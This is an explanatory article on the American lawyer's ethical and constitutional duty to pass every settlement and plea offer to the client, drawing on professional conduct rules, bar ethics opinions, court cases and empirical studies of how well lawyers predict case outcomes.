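# The lawyer's duty to convey every settlement and plea offer to the client

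## What the duty requires and why the client depends on it

In the United States, a lawyer who receives an offer to settle a client's lawsuit must tell the client about it. A defence lawyer must also convey a plea offer, in which a prosecutor proposes a lesser charge, a lighter sentence or another concession in return for a guilty plea. State rules of professional conduct impose the duty, and in criminal cases the constitutional right to counsel reinforces it. With narrow exceptions, the duty applies whatever the lawyer thinks of the offer, because the client decides whether to accept it.

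The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* describes a personal injury claim against a school district that is typical of how this duty fails in civil cases. The injured side's lawyer, Attorney A, sent a settlement offer with a deadline to Attorney B, who represented the other side. The deadline passed without an answer. Attorney A then asked the district's regular lawyer, Attorney C, about the offer, which the district's insurer had apparently rejected, and Attorney C said he had not known of it. If nobody else at the district had heard of it either, the district unknowingly lost a chance to settle.

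### Settlements, pleas and who decides them

A settlement is an agreement that ends a civil dispute, usually with one side paying and the other dropping the claim. Plea bargaining is the criminal counterpart, and a defendant who accepts a plea offer gives up a trial. Trials are now rare in the federal courts. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* shows that 1,681 of the 407,379 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, or 0.4%, ended during or after a trial, compared with 4.3% in 1990. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* reports guilty pleas in 97.7% of the 66,662 criminal cases reported to the Commission for fiscal 2025. Even in murder cases, about three in four defendants pleaded guilty.

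Neither figure measures how many offers were accepted. Judges dismiss many civil cases, and some defendants plead guilty without a bargain. Both figures also exclude state courts, which handle most American litigation. Still, with so few trials, the answer to an offer will often determine the outcome of a case.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules, a model code of conduct that states adopt with changes and enforce in their own versions. Model Rule 1.2(a) divides authority between client and lawyer. Minnesota's version, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation*, closely follows the ABA's wording. For civil cases, it provides that a lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter." Criminal defendants decide, after consulting the lawyer, what plea to enter, whether to waive a jury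 and whether to testify.

Authority over other choices is divided less strictly. The client sets the objectives of the representation, and the lawyer consults the client about the means. Clients normally defer to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical questions, such as which witnesses to call, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on concern for third parties who might be harmed. If the two disagree about means, Rule 1.2 does not specify whose view prevails. Under its official comments, the lawyer should look for a resolution that both can accept, and if that fails, the lawyer may withdraw or the client may dismiss the lawyer. With settlements and pleas, however, the client decides. A lawyer who thinks the client is settling a strong claim for too little may argue hard against it, but must accept the client's decision.

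### What the lawyer must tell the client

Rule 1.4 covers the information the client needs for these decisions. Paragraph (a)(1), in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.4 Communication*, requires the lawyer to "promptly inform the client of any decision or circumstance" for which the rules require informed consent, meaning agreement the client gives after learning enough about the risks and alternatives. Paragraph (a)(3) adds a general duty to keep the client reasonably informed about the status of the matter. Paragraph (b) requires the lawyer to explain things "to the extent reasonably necessary to permit the client to make informed decisions". A lawyer who promptly passes on an offer of money may therefore still fall short by not explaining what the money would be for or what the client would give up to get it.

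Under the ABA's Comment 2, which the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* reprints, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer in a civil dispute or a plea offer in a criminal case "must promptly inform the client of its substance". The lawyer need not do so if the client has already indicated what the answer will be or has authorized the lawyer to give it. Comments help interpret the rules and are not rules themselves, but some states have put this requirement in the rule. Michigan's Rule 1.4(a), which the State Bar of Michigan's *RI-171* (1993) quotes, expressly requires prompt notice of all settlement offers and proposed plea bargains.

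A lawyer must consult the client and obtain consent before acting on a settlement or plea offer, unless earlier discussions have already resolved the matter. During a trial, by contrast, a lawyer may have to make a tactical choice immediately and tell the client afterwards. The lawyer also keeps a good deal of freedom in how to bargain, and ordinarily need not describe negotiation strategy in detail.

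Under Comment 7, a lawyer may be justified in delaying information when the client would be likely to react imprudently to hearing it at once. The comment's example is a psychiatric diagnosis, which a lawyer might withhold if the examining psychiatrist thinks disclosure would harm the client. A lawyer may not withhold information for the lawyer's own interest or convenience, or for another person's. Even the permitted kind of delay is poorly suited to an offer with an expiry date, because the offer may lapse before the client hears of it.

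### Why the right to decide is empty without the report

A client can decide on an offer only if she knows its terms while it is still open. If her lawyer doesn't tell her about it, the offer expires or the other side withdraws it, and the case continues towards trial as if she had refused. In effect the lawyer has refused for her, although Rule 1.2(a) gives the lawyer no power to do so. The State Bar of Michigan reasoned that a lawyer cannot abide by a client's decision on an offer that the client never saw.

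A competent lawyer often knows how the client would answer an offer, but the client's answer can change during negotiations. The Michigan committee imagined a client who says on Monday, after negotiations have begun, that he will accept nothing below a certain figure. His business then suffers setbacks, and by Friday he would take less. If the lawyer relies on Monday's conversation and rejects a lower offer, the client loses a settlement he would now accept, and neither of them learns of the mistake.

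It is also hard for the client to discover that a lawyer has not passed on an offer. Rule 1.4(a)(4) requires the lawyer to answer reasonable requests for information, but a client who reasonably assumes that the lawyer would mention any offer may not think to ask.

### The no-contact rule

A client whose lawyer doesn't pass on an offer is unlikely to hear about it from the other side, because Model Rule 4.2, the no-contact rule, restricts what the opposing lawyer can do. Under the version in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.2. Communication with person represented by counsel*, a lawyer acting for a client may not discuss the matter with someone the lawyer knows is represented in it by another lawyer, unless that other lawyer consents or the law or a court order authorizes it.

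The rule exists to protect a represented person whom another lawyer contacts. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 385*, from March 2023, explains that a trained lawyer could coax a damaging admission or a poor settlement out of a layperson whose own lawyer is not there to object. For the same reason, the client cannot waive the protection. Under the Nebraska comments, a lawyer must end the conversation even if the represented person started it.

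Unless a court order or other legal authority allows it, the opposing lawyer may speak to the client about an offer only with the consent of the client's own lawyer, who may be the one withholding the offer.

In a question put to the New York County Lawyers' Association (NYCLA), a lawyer had rejected a settlement offer as inadequate and refused to submit it to his client. The offering side proposed to take it to the client in person, after telling the lawyer the time and place so that he could attend. NYCLA's *Ethics Opinion 235* (1925) did not allow this. It said that the receiving lawyer was there to judge what to do with a proposed settlement, and that "his judgment should prevail". On that view a client might never hear of an offer, because his own lawyer did not have to mention it and the other lawyer was not allowed to.

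The profession later abandoned the first half of that position. In 1970 the ABA's ethics committee declared that lawyers have a duty to inform the client of every settlement offer from the opposing party, and in 1988 the New York County committee itself wrote that the lawyer "may not arrogate to himself or herself this determination". The New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Duty to Disclose All Settlement Offers* quotes both opinions. There was no specific rule on communication until the ABA adopted Model Rule 1.4 in 1983, as Washington State Bar News' *RPC 1.4* (2024) notes. The ban on direct contact by the opposing lawyer remained in place throughout, so clients today depend on the duty to report about as heavily as a client in 1925 would have.

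### What the offering side can do

Rule 4.2 bars a lawyer from writing directly to an opposing party who has a lawyer, but the parties themselves may still talk to each other. ABA Formal Opinion 92-362 (1992) concerns a plaintiff's lawyer who has made an offer, heard nothing back and suspects that the opposing lawyer never passed it on. The ABA committee concluded that the plaintiff's lawyer must tell the plaintiff whether the lawyer believes the offers are getting through, and that the plaintiff is free to contact the other party directly.

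Part of the argument, as summarized in McGuireWoods' *ABA-362*, is that the ABA's older code also prohibited a lawyer from causing another person to communicate with the opposing party, while Model Rule 4.2 has no such words. The State Bar of Michigan found this unconvincing and rejected the opinion in 1993. It said the drafters had left the phrase out because another provision, Rule 8.4(a), already stops lawyers from doing through other people what they may not do themselves, and that the ABA committee had declined to address that provision. In Michigan's view, a lawyer who tells a client that the offer has probably not arrived, that the lawyer cannot deliver it and that the client can is effectively inviting the client to deliver it. Michigan preferred that a lawyer who knows of a withheld offer report the opposing lawyer to the disciplinary authorities, though its committee admitted that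 it was unclear how anyone would find out that an offer had been withheld.

Michigan's argument about Rule 8.4(a) has some merit, and the Wisconsin Law Journal (2012) noted the same tension. But the later material supports the ABA's position. Nebraska's comments to Rule 4.2 allow a lawyer to advise a client about a communication that the client is legally entitled to make. The D.C. Bar goes further and lets the lawyer suggest the contact, even though the District's Rule 4.2 still contains the phrase about causing another to communicate. It says direct contact is perhaps most commonly helpful when negotiations have stalled and one party doubts that its proposals have reached the other. It allows the lawyer to help with talking points or draft a letter, but not to script the conversation, listen in, or prepare a binding agreement for the client to present. A second ABA opinion, 11-461 (2011),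 would even let the lawyer draft an agreement. Several state bars are stricter.

The school district case suggests that an opponent can also get an offer to the client through a second lawyer. The Illinois committee found no violation when Attorney A told Attorney C about the offer, because C also represented the district. Few clients have a second lawyer, though, and all these routes depend on the opponent becoming suspicious and thinking it worthwhile to try again.

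A criminal defendant is less likely to learn of an offer from the other side. The prosecutor who makes the offer is a lawyer bound by the no-contact rule, and has no lay client who could telephone the accused. In the State Bar of Michigan's *CI 892*, a lawyer negotiating pleas with the foreign counsel of foreign defendants believed that his offers were not reaching the defendants, and asked whether he could send each offer to them and their counsel at the same time. The committee found nothing in the facts to permit it.

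### Withholding, bad advice and unauthorized acceptance

Withholding an offer differs from other ways of mishandling it, and the differences affect what a client can later prove. A lawyer withholds an offer by failing to report it, whether by choice or by neglect. A lawyer who reports the offer but misjudges it gives bad advice, for instance by telling a defendant that the prosecution cannot win when it plainly can. A lawyer may also accept an offer without authority, which commits or appears to commit the client to a bargain the client never approved.

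A client who received bad advice about an offer still made a choice, so any complaint is about the quality of the explanation under Rule 1.4(b) or the lawyer's competence. Accepting an offer without the client's authority directly violates Rule 1.2(a), and it tends to be discovered because somebody has to pay the money or sign the release. To prevent it, the ABA's settlement guidelines call for the lawyer to obtain the client's specific consent to the full final terms, according to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Examining ABA Guidelines on Settlement Negotiations*. A withheld offer leaves less evidence, because the client has made no choice that anyone could examine, has signed nothing, and may learn of the offer years later or never.

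### The constitutional test in outline

For criminal defendants, the U.S. Supreme Court set a further standard in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). A Florida defendant facing the death penalty claimed that his lawyer had prepared poorly for sentencing, and he lost. The Court held that the Sixth Amendment right to counsel is a right to effective counsel, and that a defendant who claims ineffective assistance must prove both deficient performance and prejudice. Performance is deficient if it falls below an objective standard of reasonableness, though judges strongly presume that the lawyer acted competently. Prejudice means a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the error, which is a probability high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. The Court listed consulting the defendant on important decisions and reporting important developments among counsel's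 basic duties. It also called professional standards "only guides", so a breach of Rule 1.4 does not by itself prove a constitutional violation. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Court applied the test to a plea offer that the defendant's lawyer had let expire without telling him. The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions, so a civil client who loses a settlement in the same way must instead seek professional discipline or sue for malpractice.

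## What counts as an offer and how it must be reported

A client who complains that a lawyer withheld an offer must first show that the other side made one. California's rules are more precise on this point than the Model Rules, which do not define an offer. Comment 2 to Model Rule 1.4 does not distinguish a signed letter from a passing remark.

### Written and spoken offers

Under Rule 1.4.1 of the State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a lawyer in a criminal case must promptly communicate to the client all terms and conditions of a proposed plea bargain or "other dispositive offer" (one that would end the case), even if it is not in writing. In any other case, the lawyer must promptly communicate "all amounts, terms, and conditions" of any written settlement offer. Only the comment to the rule covers spoken civil offers, which the lawyer must communicate if they are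 a "significant development" under Rule 1.4. California does not discipline lawyers for breaching comments, so a lawyer who failed to report a significant spoken offer would face discipline for breaching Rule 1.4(a)(3) instead.

A state statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6103.5*, repeats the duty for written settlement offers and does not mention spoken ones. Under the statute, if a later lawsuit involves a dispute over whether an offer existed or whether the lawyer communicated it, either party can obtain the written offer and the lawyer's communication through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

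The written-offer rule dates from 1979, according to *Drafting Team Report and Recommendation* (Kornberg, Langford and Brown, 2015). A 1989 revision added spoken offers in criminal cases, because most plea negotiation is oral. The drafters kept the rule limited to written offers in civil cases. They explained in a 1986 discussion draft that opposing lawyers trade figures back and forth, often within a range the client has already approved, and that it would be "untenable" to make a lawyer contact the client after every move. They added that an opponent who wanted to be sure an offer reached the client could put it in writing. This option is useful because the no-contact rule keeps the opposing lawyer from contacting the client directly.

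In 2015 Kornberg's team proposed abolishing the distinction and requiring lawyers to report every offer. They argued that the client should judge whether an offer is significant. Bob Kehr, who commented on the draft, replied that nobody had shown the existing rule was deficient, and that an absolute duty would expose lawyers to lawsuits over trivial offers. In the State Bar of California's *Post-Agenda E-mails, etc* (2015), a commenter named Tuft also objected that opposing lawyers often disagree sharply about whether a spoken remark was an offer at all. Kornberg answered that in 35 years of practice he had not found offers hard to identify, and that his firm told clients about all settlement discussions anyway. The proposal failed, and Rule 1.4.1 of the State Bar of California's *California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018), which took effect that November, still includes the word "written".

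Tuft had a point about proof, since a disciplinary authority can establish what a letter said much more easily than what somebody said in conversation. But as Kornberg's team correctly noted, the significance test lets lawyers judge which spoken offers are important enough to report, a judgement the rest of the rule takes away from them.

Some lawyers seem to apply that test to written offers too, although it doesn't cover them. In Bradford & Barthel's *the dirty truth about settlement offers* (2026), a defence lawyer in California workers' compensation cases recalls representatives of injured workers insisting that they only have to communicate offers they think are important. He had sent written offers to one worker's lawyers and was told that the man wanted $100,000 for a claim worth a few thousand dollars according to a medical evaluation. The worker later dismissed his lawyers, said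 they had never told him of any offer and denied asking for $100,000. The case settled that day. This is the opposing lawyer's account, and he acknowledges that the worker might have been lying.

The wording of the duty varies by jurisdiction. Kornberg's team counted seven jurisdictions, California and Michigan among them, that put the duty to communicate offers in the rule itself. Hawaii's rule, like California's, specifies written offers in civil cases. New York's lists settlement and plea offers among the "material developments" a lawyer must report. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.4* applies to any settlement offer in a civil case, whether or not it is in writing.

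California has slightly narrowed its rule for criminal cases. The version before 2018 covered "any offer". In *Communication of settlement offers (Rule 1.4.1)*, Fellner and Powell-Chen (2017) thought the new word "dispositive" might give defence lawyers a little discretion over offers that would not end the case, such as a prosecutor's offer to agree to a postponement. The Supreme Court's test in *Missouri v. Frye* refers instead to a "formal" offer.

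### Corridor figures and invitations to negotiate

If a defence lawyer tells the plaintiff's lawyer outside the courtroom, "We could do forty thousand," that is a settlement offer under the D.C. or Michigan rule, and the client must be told. In California, the duty to report a spoken offer depends on whether it is a significant development. Forty thousand dollars on a claim worth fifty thousand plainly is. Fayard (2019) thinks a lawyer may decide not to report a spoken offer of mere nuisance value, though he accepts that the State Bar could examine the decision. Under the comments to Rule 1.4, significance depends on the surrounding facts and circumstances, so the lawyer's low opinion of the figure may not be enough to justify leaving the offer unreported.

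An invitation to negotiate is harder to classify because it contains nothing the client could accept. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Rule 1.4* addresses this by requiring lawyers to tell clients about communications from another party that "may significantly affect settlement or resolution of the matter", whether or not they are offers. The D.C. comments similarly expect a negotiating lawyer to tell the client about communications from the other party and to help the client decide on a "serious offer".

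The best illustration is *Rizzo v. Haines*, a malpractice case decided by the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Stout, 1989). Frank Rizzo, a Philadelphia police officer, was off duty when a city police vehicle rear-ended his car. His injuries worsened, and he was partly paralysed after surgery. He sued the city. At a conference in April 1975, the city's lawyer, Moran, offered $300,000 plus a lifetime pension. Rizzo's lawyer, Haines, took the mention of a pension for a passing remark, partly because the city had already refused Rizzo one. He wrote two letters asking for details, got no reply and did not find out elsewhere what the pension was worth.

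During the trial, the judge suggested settling at $550,000, and Haines refused without consulting Rizzo. Moran then told him, "I've got more than 550, what do you really want". Haines said $2 million and did not ask how much more than $550,000 Moran could offer. Moran testified that he could have offered up to $750,000, and Rizzo testified that he had authorized Haines to settle for $700,000 to $750,000. The jury awarded $450,000.

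Moran's question was hardly an offer in the contractual sense, since "more than 550" is not a price. The trial court called it an "inquiry-offer" and faulted Haines for not properly discussing it with Rizzo and for not disclosing the judge's figure, which had come from neither side. The Supreme Court affirmed, holding that a lawyer must communicate and investigate all settlement offers because the client's choice must be informed. *Rizzo* concerns negligence and does not interpret a disciplinary rule, but it shows the danger of reporting only the remarks a lawyer considers offers. A lawyer who isn't sure whether a remark was an offer can ask the other side and tell the client about it in the meantime.

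The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2002) says that lawyers need not pass on all correspondence, but must ordinarily report the substance of any settlement offer. A bankruptcy lawyer had asked whether he had to convey a creditor's proposal that the client reaffirm a debt, which means agreeing to remain liable for it despite the bankruptcy. The committee did not decide whether the proposal was a settlement offer, which was a question of bankruptcy law.

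### Proposals to mediate or arbitrate

An opponent may name no figure but propose another way of resolving the dispute, such as mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties negotiate, or arbitration, in which a private decision-maker rules on the case. The State Bar of Michigan's *RI-255* (1996) treats such a proposal as akin to a settlement offer, which the lawyer must convey. The lawyer must also explain the procedure well enough for the client to choose: what it costs, whether one person or a panel decides, how the parties present their cases, how long a decision takes and whether it binds them.

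The Michigan committee relied on Pennsylvania opinion 90-125, which also requires the lawyer to convey a mediation proposal and follow the client's decision. Under the Pennsylvania opinion, a lawyer who fails to pass on the proposal may not charge the client for trial preparation that the failure made necessary. The opinion makes an exception for a client who has told the lawyer to make all procedural decisions. The Michigan committee said it agreed with Pennsylvania, but its reasoning rules out that exception. It considered the choice between a public trial and a private process neither technical nor tactical, so even a lawyer with authority over all procedure must consult the client. Michigan has the better argument, because a client who leaves scheduling and motions to the lawyer has not obviously given up the chance to avoid a trial.

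California's Rule 1.4.1 does not mention mediation, and a bare proposal to mediate contains no "amounts" to report. It could still be a significant development, and Rule 1.4(a)(2) separately requires lawyers to consult clients about the means of pursuing their objectives.

### Counter-offers and offers with conditions

A counter-offer from the opponent is a new offer, so the duty applies to it too. In California the lawyer must report every written counter-offer, even one that changes the figure by only a few hundred dollars. The lawyer can avoid some of these calls to the client by agreeing on a range beforehand, though such standing instructions raise separate questions.

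Under ordinary contract law, a counter-offer rejects the offer it answers, so a lawyer who replies to a $60,000 offer with a demand for $90,000 before telling the client has probably ended the client's chance to accept the $60,000. The other side may also lower its offer. Shortly before Rizzo's trial, Haines raised his demand from $1.2 million to $2 million, which Rizzo testified he had never authorized. The city responded by cutting its offer from $300,000 and a pension to $50,000, and Moran testified that he had lowered the offer because Haines had raised the demand.

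The duty to report offers covers conditional ones. California requires lawyers to communicate the conditions along with the amounts, which presupposes that conditional offers count. Tuft, citing the 1997 decision *Matter of Yagman*, noted that the State Bar went further and applied the earlier rule even to "nonbinding" written offers, which the recipient could not have turned into a contract by accepting. In *Victorino v. FCA* (2017), a federal court likewise found no exception for particular types of written offer. Moran's pension proposal shows why a broad rule is sensible. It depended on approval from other city departments, but Moran considered it firm because he believed he could get the approval. A client can decide whether to pursue such an offer if the lawyer reports the uncertainty along with it.

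### Promptness and the expiry date

Neither the Model Rules nor California's rules specify how many days "promptly" allows. When an offer has an expiry date, the purpose of the duty implies that the report must arrive early enough for the client to understand the offer, ask questions, decide and have the answer delivered before the offer lapses. A client who hears of a ten-day offer on the ninth day has technically heard in time, but she has one day to decide instead of ten. Lawyers are not entitled to wait even when the deadline is distant, because the opponent may withdraw the offer early.

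California gives lawyers less room to delay telling a client about an offer than the ABA's comment on imprudent reactions does. California's Rule 1.4(c) allows delay only if the lawyer reasonably believes that the news would probably lead the client to do something that could put the client or somebody else in imminent danger. A lawyer who expects the client to lose her temper over a low offer does not meet that test.

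The comment to California's rule requires a lawyer to communicate a significant spoken offer in a civil case but leaves out the word "promptly", as Shelly Skinner, a lawyer who writes on legal ethics, has noticed. Rule 1.4(a)(3) does not clearly add a requirement of promptness, because there the word applies to answering the client's requests. Rule 1.4(a)(1), on matters that need the client's informed consent, may add one, and the ABA's comment derives the duty to report offers from the equivalent paragraph of the Model Rules. Skinner recommends treating spoken and written offers alike, since a client may want time to consult family and friends. A spoken offer made during a recess may also be gone by the end of the day.

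If the lawyer cannot find the client, an approaching deadline does not give the lawyer the power to accept an offer. State Bar opinions that Kornberg's team summarized suggest searching public records, sending certified mail, contacting relatives or colleagues, and hiring an investigator. The lawyer "should not weigh the value of the client's case" against the cost of a reasonably diligent search.

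### The report and the advice

California requires lawyers to report every amount, term and condition, which leaves less room for dispute than Comment 2's requirement to report the "substance" of an offer. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer who omits a minor term could claim to have conveyed the substance, but both standards require lawyers to report any term that might change the client's answer. An adequate report therefore gives the amount, who would pay it and when, which claims the client would give up, any conditions, and the deadline. The easiest way to provide all this is to send the client a copy of the offer.

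Sending the client a copy of the offer is not enough, because Rule 1.4(b) also requires an explanation, and the offer may omit some of what the client most needs to know. For example, according to the Underwood Law Firm's *A Guide to Statutory California Settlement Offers*, either side may make a written offer under section 998 of California's Code of Civil Procedure up to ten days before trial. A plaintiff who declines such an offer and then fails to win a more favourable judgment must pay the defendant's costs from the time of the offer. Fong (2025), in *California Code of Civil Procedure Section 998*, imagines a plaintiff who claims $950,000 and wins $375,000, then loses the entire award to the defendant's costs and owes a further $18,000. A client could read every term of a section 998 offer without learning of this risk.

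The lawyer may not give a recommendation instead of reporting the offer. A lawyer who says only "They sent something silly, I'd ignore it" has given the client an opinion without saying what was offered.

California does not require lawyers to report offers to clients in writing. In 2015, Jayne Kim, commenting for the State Bar's disciplinary prosecutors, proposed requiring a written report to reduce disputes over whether a lawyer had told the client and to give the client a document to show another adviser. Kornberg's team postponed the question until the Commission had decided which offers the rule should cover. Fellner and Powell-Chen advise lawyers to report even spoken offers in writing. Their advice is sound because section 6103.5 allows the parties to a later lawsuit to obtain the communication.

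### Companies and class actions

When the client is an organization, the lawyer should address the appropriate officials under the ABA's Comment 6, since informing every member is often impossible. California's rule on offers is more specific. It defines "client" to include a person with authority to accept the settlement or plea, so telling a manager with no power to settle would not be enough. A lawyer may report through an intermediary. Kehr called this common and proper if the lawyer reasonably believes the intermediary is reliable and authorized to communicate for the client. An organization with many routine cases may also arrange for limited or occasional reporting.

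This definition of "client" could mislead a lawyer authorized by a client to settle, who "possesses the authority to accept" and might conclude that an offer has reached the "client" as soon as it reaches the lawyer. Fellner and Powell-Chen reject that reading. Section 6103.5 supports them, because it refers to a person who has the authority to accept and is "employing" the lawyer.

In a class action, one or more named representatives sue on behalf of a larger group. Rule 1.4.1 requires the lawyer to inform all the named representatives, while section 6103.5 refers to "a representative of the class". A lawyer who told only one of several representatives might therefore comply with the statute but break the rule.

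### One offer reported two ways

For example, a woman is suing her former employer over an injury at work. On 1 March the company's lawyer emails her lawyer an offer to pay $60,000 if she drops all claims and keeps the settlement and the events behind it confidential. The offer expires at the end of 11 March. Her lawyer calls her on 2 March and says, "They offered sixty."

The lawyer calls the client promptly and gives her the right figure but doesn't mention the deadline. She decides to wait for a medical report, due on 15 March, that will tell her whether she needs surgery, and the offer expires before then. Had she known about the deadline, she could have asked the clinic to hurry, asked the company for another week, or decided without the report.

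She also doesn't know about the confidentiality clause, and she has been planning to give evidence for two former colleagues with similar injuries. If she knew the full terms, she could refuse the money to stay free to speak, ask for an exception covering testimony, or offer to take $50,000 without the clause. After the short report, she can only accept or refuse the amount. If she accepts, she will first see the clause when the settlement agreement arrives for signature, after her lawyer has already told the company that she accepts. If she refuses because she was hoping for $70,000, she will have done so without knowing the full terms.

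The full report takes perhaps a minute longer: "They'll pay $60,000 if you drop everything. You couldn't talk about the settlement or about what happened. We have until the end of the 11th. I'm sending you the email now." The lawyer should also advise the client on the offer. If the fee is one third and the expenses are $3,000, the client would keep $37,000. The lawyer should explain how far the confidentiality clause extends, what a jury might award and how the medical report could change the claim's value. The lawyer may also say that $60,000 is too low.

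In California, the short report breaches Rule 1.4.1 whatever the client answers, because the offer was in writing and the lawyer left out terms. Under the Model Rules, the lawyer could argue only weakly that the figure was the substance of the offer, because the two omitted terms set the client's deadline and what she would have to give up.

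## Why offers the lawyer thinks worthless must be passed on

For decades, ethics committees have required lawyers to report even offers that seem worthless. A lawyer who thinks $60,000 is too little for an injury claim can report the offer and say so. Many lawyers would see no point in reporting an offer of $600, since the client would almost certainly refuse it and hearing about it might only upset her.

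### What the ethics committees decided

The ABA's Formal Opinion 326 (1970) told lawyers to report every settlement offer. It interpreted the Model Code of Professional Responsibility, which preceded the Model Rules and likewise left the decision to settle to the client. The opinion quoted Drinker's treatise *Legal Ethics*, which warned that a lawyer's interest in being paid may "cloud his judgment as to what is best for the client".

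Texas *Opinion 396* (1979) accepts that recognizing a bad offer is part of the professional judgement clients pay for, and calls the lawyer's view of whether an offer is adequate "itself a measure of competence". But it concludes that the lawyer should use that competence to give the client analysis and a recommendation on every offer. After the lawyer has disclosed the offer and given advice, "the burden of decision then shifts to the client". This also protects the lawyer, because a client who refuses a good offer against advice is solely responsible for that choice.

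The New York County Lawyers' Association's *Ethics Opinion 667-1988* requires the lawyer to report an offer even if it is "insubstantial" or below what the client earlier called acceptable, because the client may have changed their mind. Older opinions, including two the Association issued in 1925 and 1926, had required lawyers to report offers that were in the client's best interests. The 1988 committee objected to letting the lawyer decide which offers those were, and overruled the Association's two earlier opinions to the extent that they differed.

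The committee relied partly on the fact that the Code listed no offers that a lawyer could keep from a client. That argument is weak, because the drafters may not have thought about trivial offers. The argument about authority is stronger, because a lawyer who may withhold worthless offers must first decide which offers are worthless.

In *Scope of Representation* (1989), Virginia's ethics committee considered an offer to two former employees who claimed stock in a company. The company proposed that they drop the claim, pay it some money, admit what they had done, accept an injunction and give information about its president for his divorce case. In return, the company and its president would not start criminal proceedings against them. The employees' lawyer thought the proposal was absurd and sheer intimidation, but the committee still required the lawyer to pass it on and to counsel the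 clients about the pitfalls of accepting. That was surely right even if the lawyer's view of the offer was correct, because the clients needed to know that their former employer was talking about criminal charges.

The State Bar of Michigan's *CI-876* (1983) was more lenient. It adopted Opinion 326 as its guiding principle but excused lawyers from reporting proposals that make no substantial change to earlier offers. That exception would suit a negotiation in which the opponent moves from $600 to $650. Michigan's later Rule 1.4(a) leaves little room for it.

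### What an offer is worth to a particular client

Suppose that a woman will receive $200,000 if she wins at trial and nothing if she loses. Taking the case to a verdict will cost her another $30,000 either way, and the defendant offers her $40,000. If p is her chance of winning, a trial is worth on average:

$200,000 × p − $30,000

A trial is worth more on average than the $40,000 offer only if the client's chance of winning is greater than 70,000 ÷ 200,000, or 35%. If her lawyer puts that chance at 50%, a trial is worth $70,000 on average, and the lawyer may regard the offer as an insult. By the same calculation, even a trivial offer of $600 is better than going to trial if her chance of winning is below about 15%.

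She can't receive the average, though. She will end up either $170,000 better off or $30,000 worse off, and how badly the second result would hurt depends on facts outside the case file. Economists often model caution about risk by assuming that people care about proportional changes in their wealth, so that going from $50,000 to $100,000 matters as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. If w is her wealth in thousands of dollars, her break-even chance is then:

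ln((w + 40) ÷ (w − 30)) ÷ ln((w + 170) ÷ (w − 30))

A claimant with $1 million should refuse the offer if her chance of winning is above about 37%, which is close to the simple answer. A claimant with $50,000 should refuse only above about 63%, because losing would leave her with $20,000. If both have an even chance of winning identical lawsuits, the poorer claimant should accept the $40,000 even though the richer one should refuse it.

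A lawyer may know the evidence thoroughly but not the client's finances. Clients also have reasons to settle that have nothing to do with money, such as a dread of giving evidence or a wish to move abroad. The Texas committee relied on the Code's Ethical Consideration 7-8, which lets the client decide whether to give up something legally obtainable because of "non-legal factors". A client may not have told her lawyer about these factors, and may not have thought hard about them until an offer was made.

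### How well lawyers predict results

The lawyer usually estimates the chance of winning. An article in Dispute Resolution Magazine (2015) warns that calculations based on such estimates are no more certain than a traditional case evaluation in prose, because they depend on human judgment.

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues tested those estimates in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010). They asked American lawyers, each with a case expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, what minimum result they would count as a win and how likely they were to get at least that. They interviewed the lawyers again once the cases were over. The final sample was 481 lawyers in 44 states, 70% of them with civil cases. On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting or beating their goals, and they did so in 57% of cases.

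The average gap of seven points is modest, but it combines larger errors in both directions. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less estimated 27% on average and succeeded about 48% of the time. Those who put their chances above 65% were overconfident, and in general the most confident were the furthest off. According to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, lawyers who claimed a chance of 86% to 100% achieved their aims only 70% of the time. Predictions by civil plaintiffs' lawyers were further off than those of the whole sample. They predicted a 65% success rate and achieved 52%, while civil defence lawyers predicted the same rate and achieved 63%.

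The claimant with $50,000 had a break-even chance of 63%, so she should refuse the offer if her chance is 65% and accept it if her chance is 52%. A lawyer who misjudged her chance by as much as the average plaintiff's lawyer does would therefore reach the wrong answer.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were about as overconfident as the others. Before 212 of the lawyers gave an estimate, the researchers asked them to list reasons they might fail, but their average estimate was 64.3%, the same as everyone else's. Afterwards, 66% of the lawyers claimed to have reached their minimum goal, though only 57% had. If lawyers misremember their goals, that may explain why they learn little from their results.

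The study has some weaknesses. The researchers re-interviewed only 481 of the 859 lawyers they first surveyed, mostly because courts had postponed the other trials. The lawyers also set their own goals, and 59% of the cases settled, so "success" often meant a settlement that met the lawyer's minimum rather than a favourable verdict.

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008, reprinted in the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *A Mediation Skills Workshop*) examined 2,054 California civil cases, reported between late 2002 and the end of 2005, in which settlement talks failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator decided the claim. It compared each side's last settlement position with the award, and counted a refusal as an error if the result was no better for the side that refused than the offer. Plaintiffs made errors in 61.2% of cases and defendants in 24.3%. The average error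 cost plaintiffs $43,100 and defendants $1.14 million. Gage (2009), in *Making the right decision at mediation*, points out that the plaintiffs' figure leaves out their legal fees and expenses.

The study defines errors with hindsight, so it doesn't show that plaintiffs and their lawyers misjudge offers three times out of five. A claimant with a 50% chance of winning $200,000 is right, on average, to refuse $40,000, but the study would still record an error half the time. The study's averages imply that awards exceeded the defendants' last offers by roughly $420,000 per case, before the plaintiffs' legal costs. Plaintiffs as a group gained by refusing because a minority won very large sums, but most would have done at least as well by accepting. A client may sensibly prefer the offer because they have only one case, whereas a lawyer's gains and losses can average out over many.

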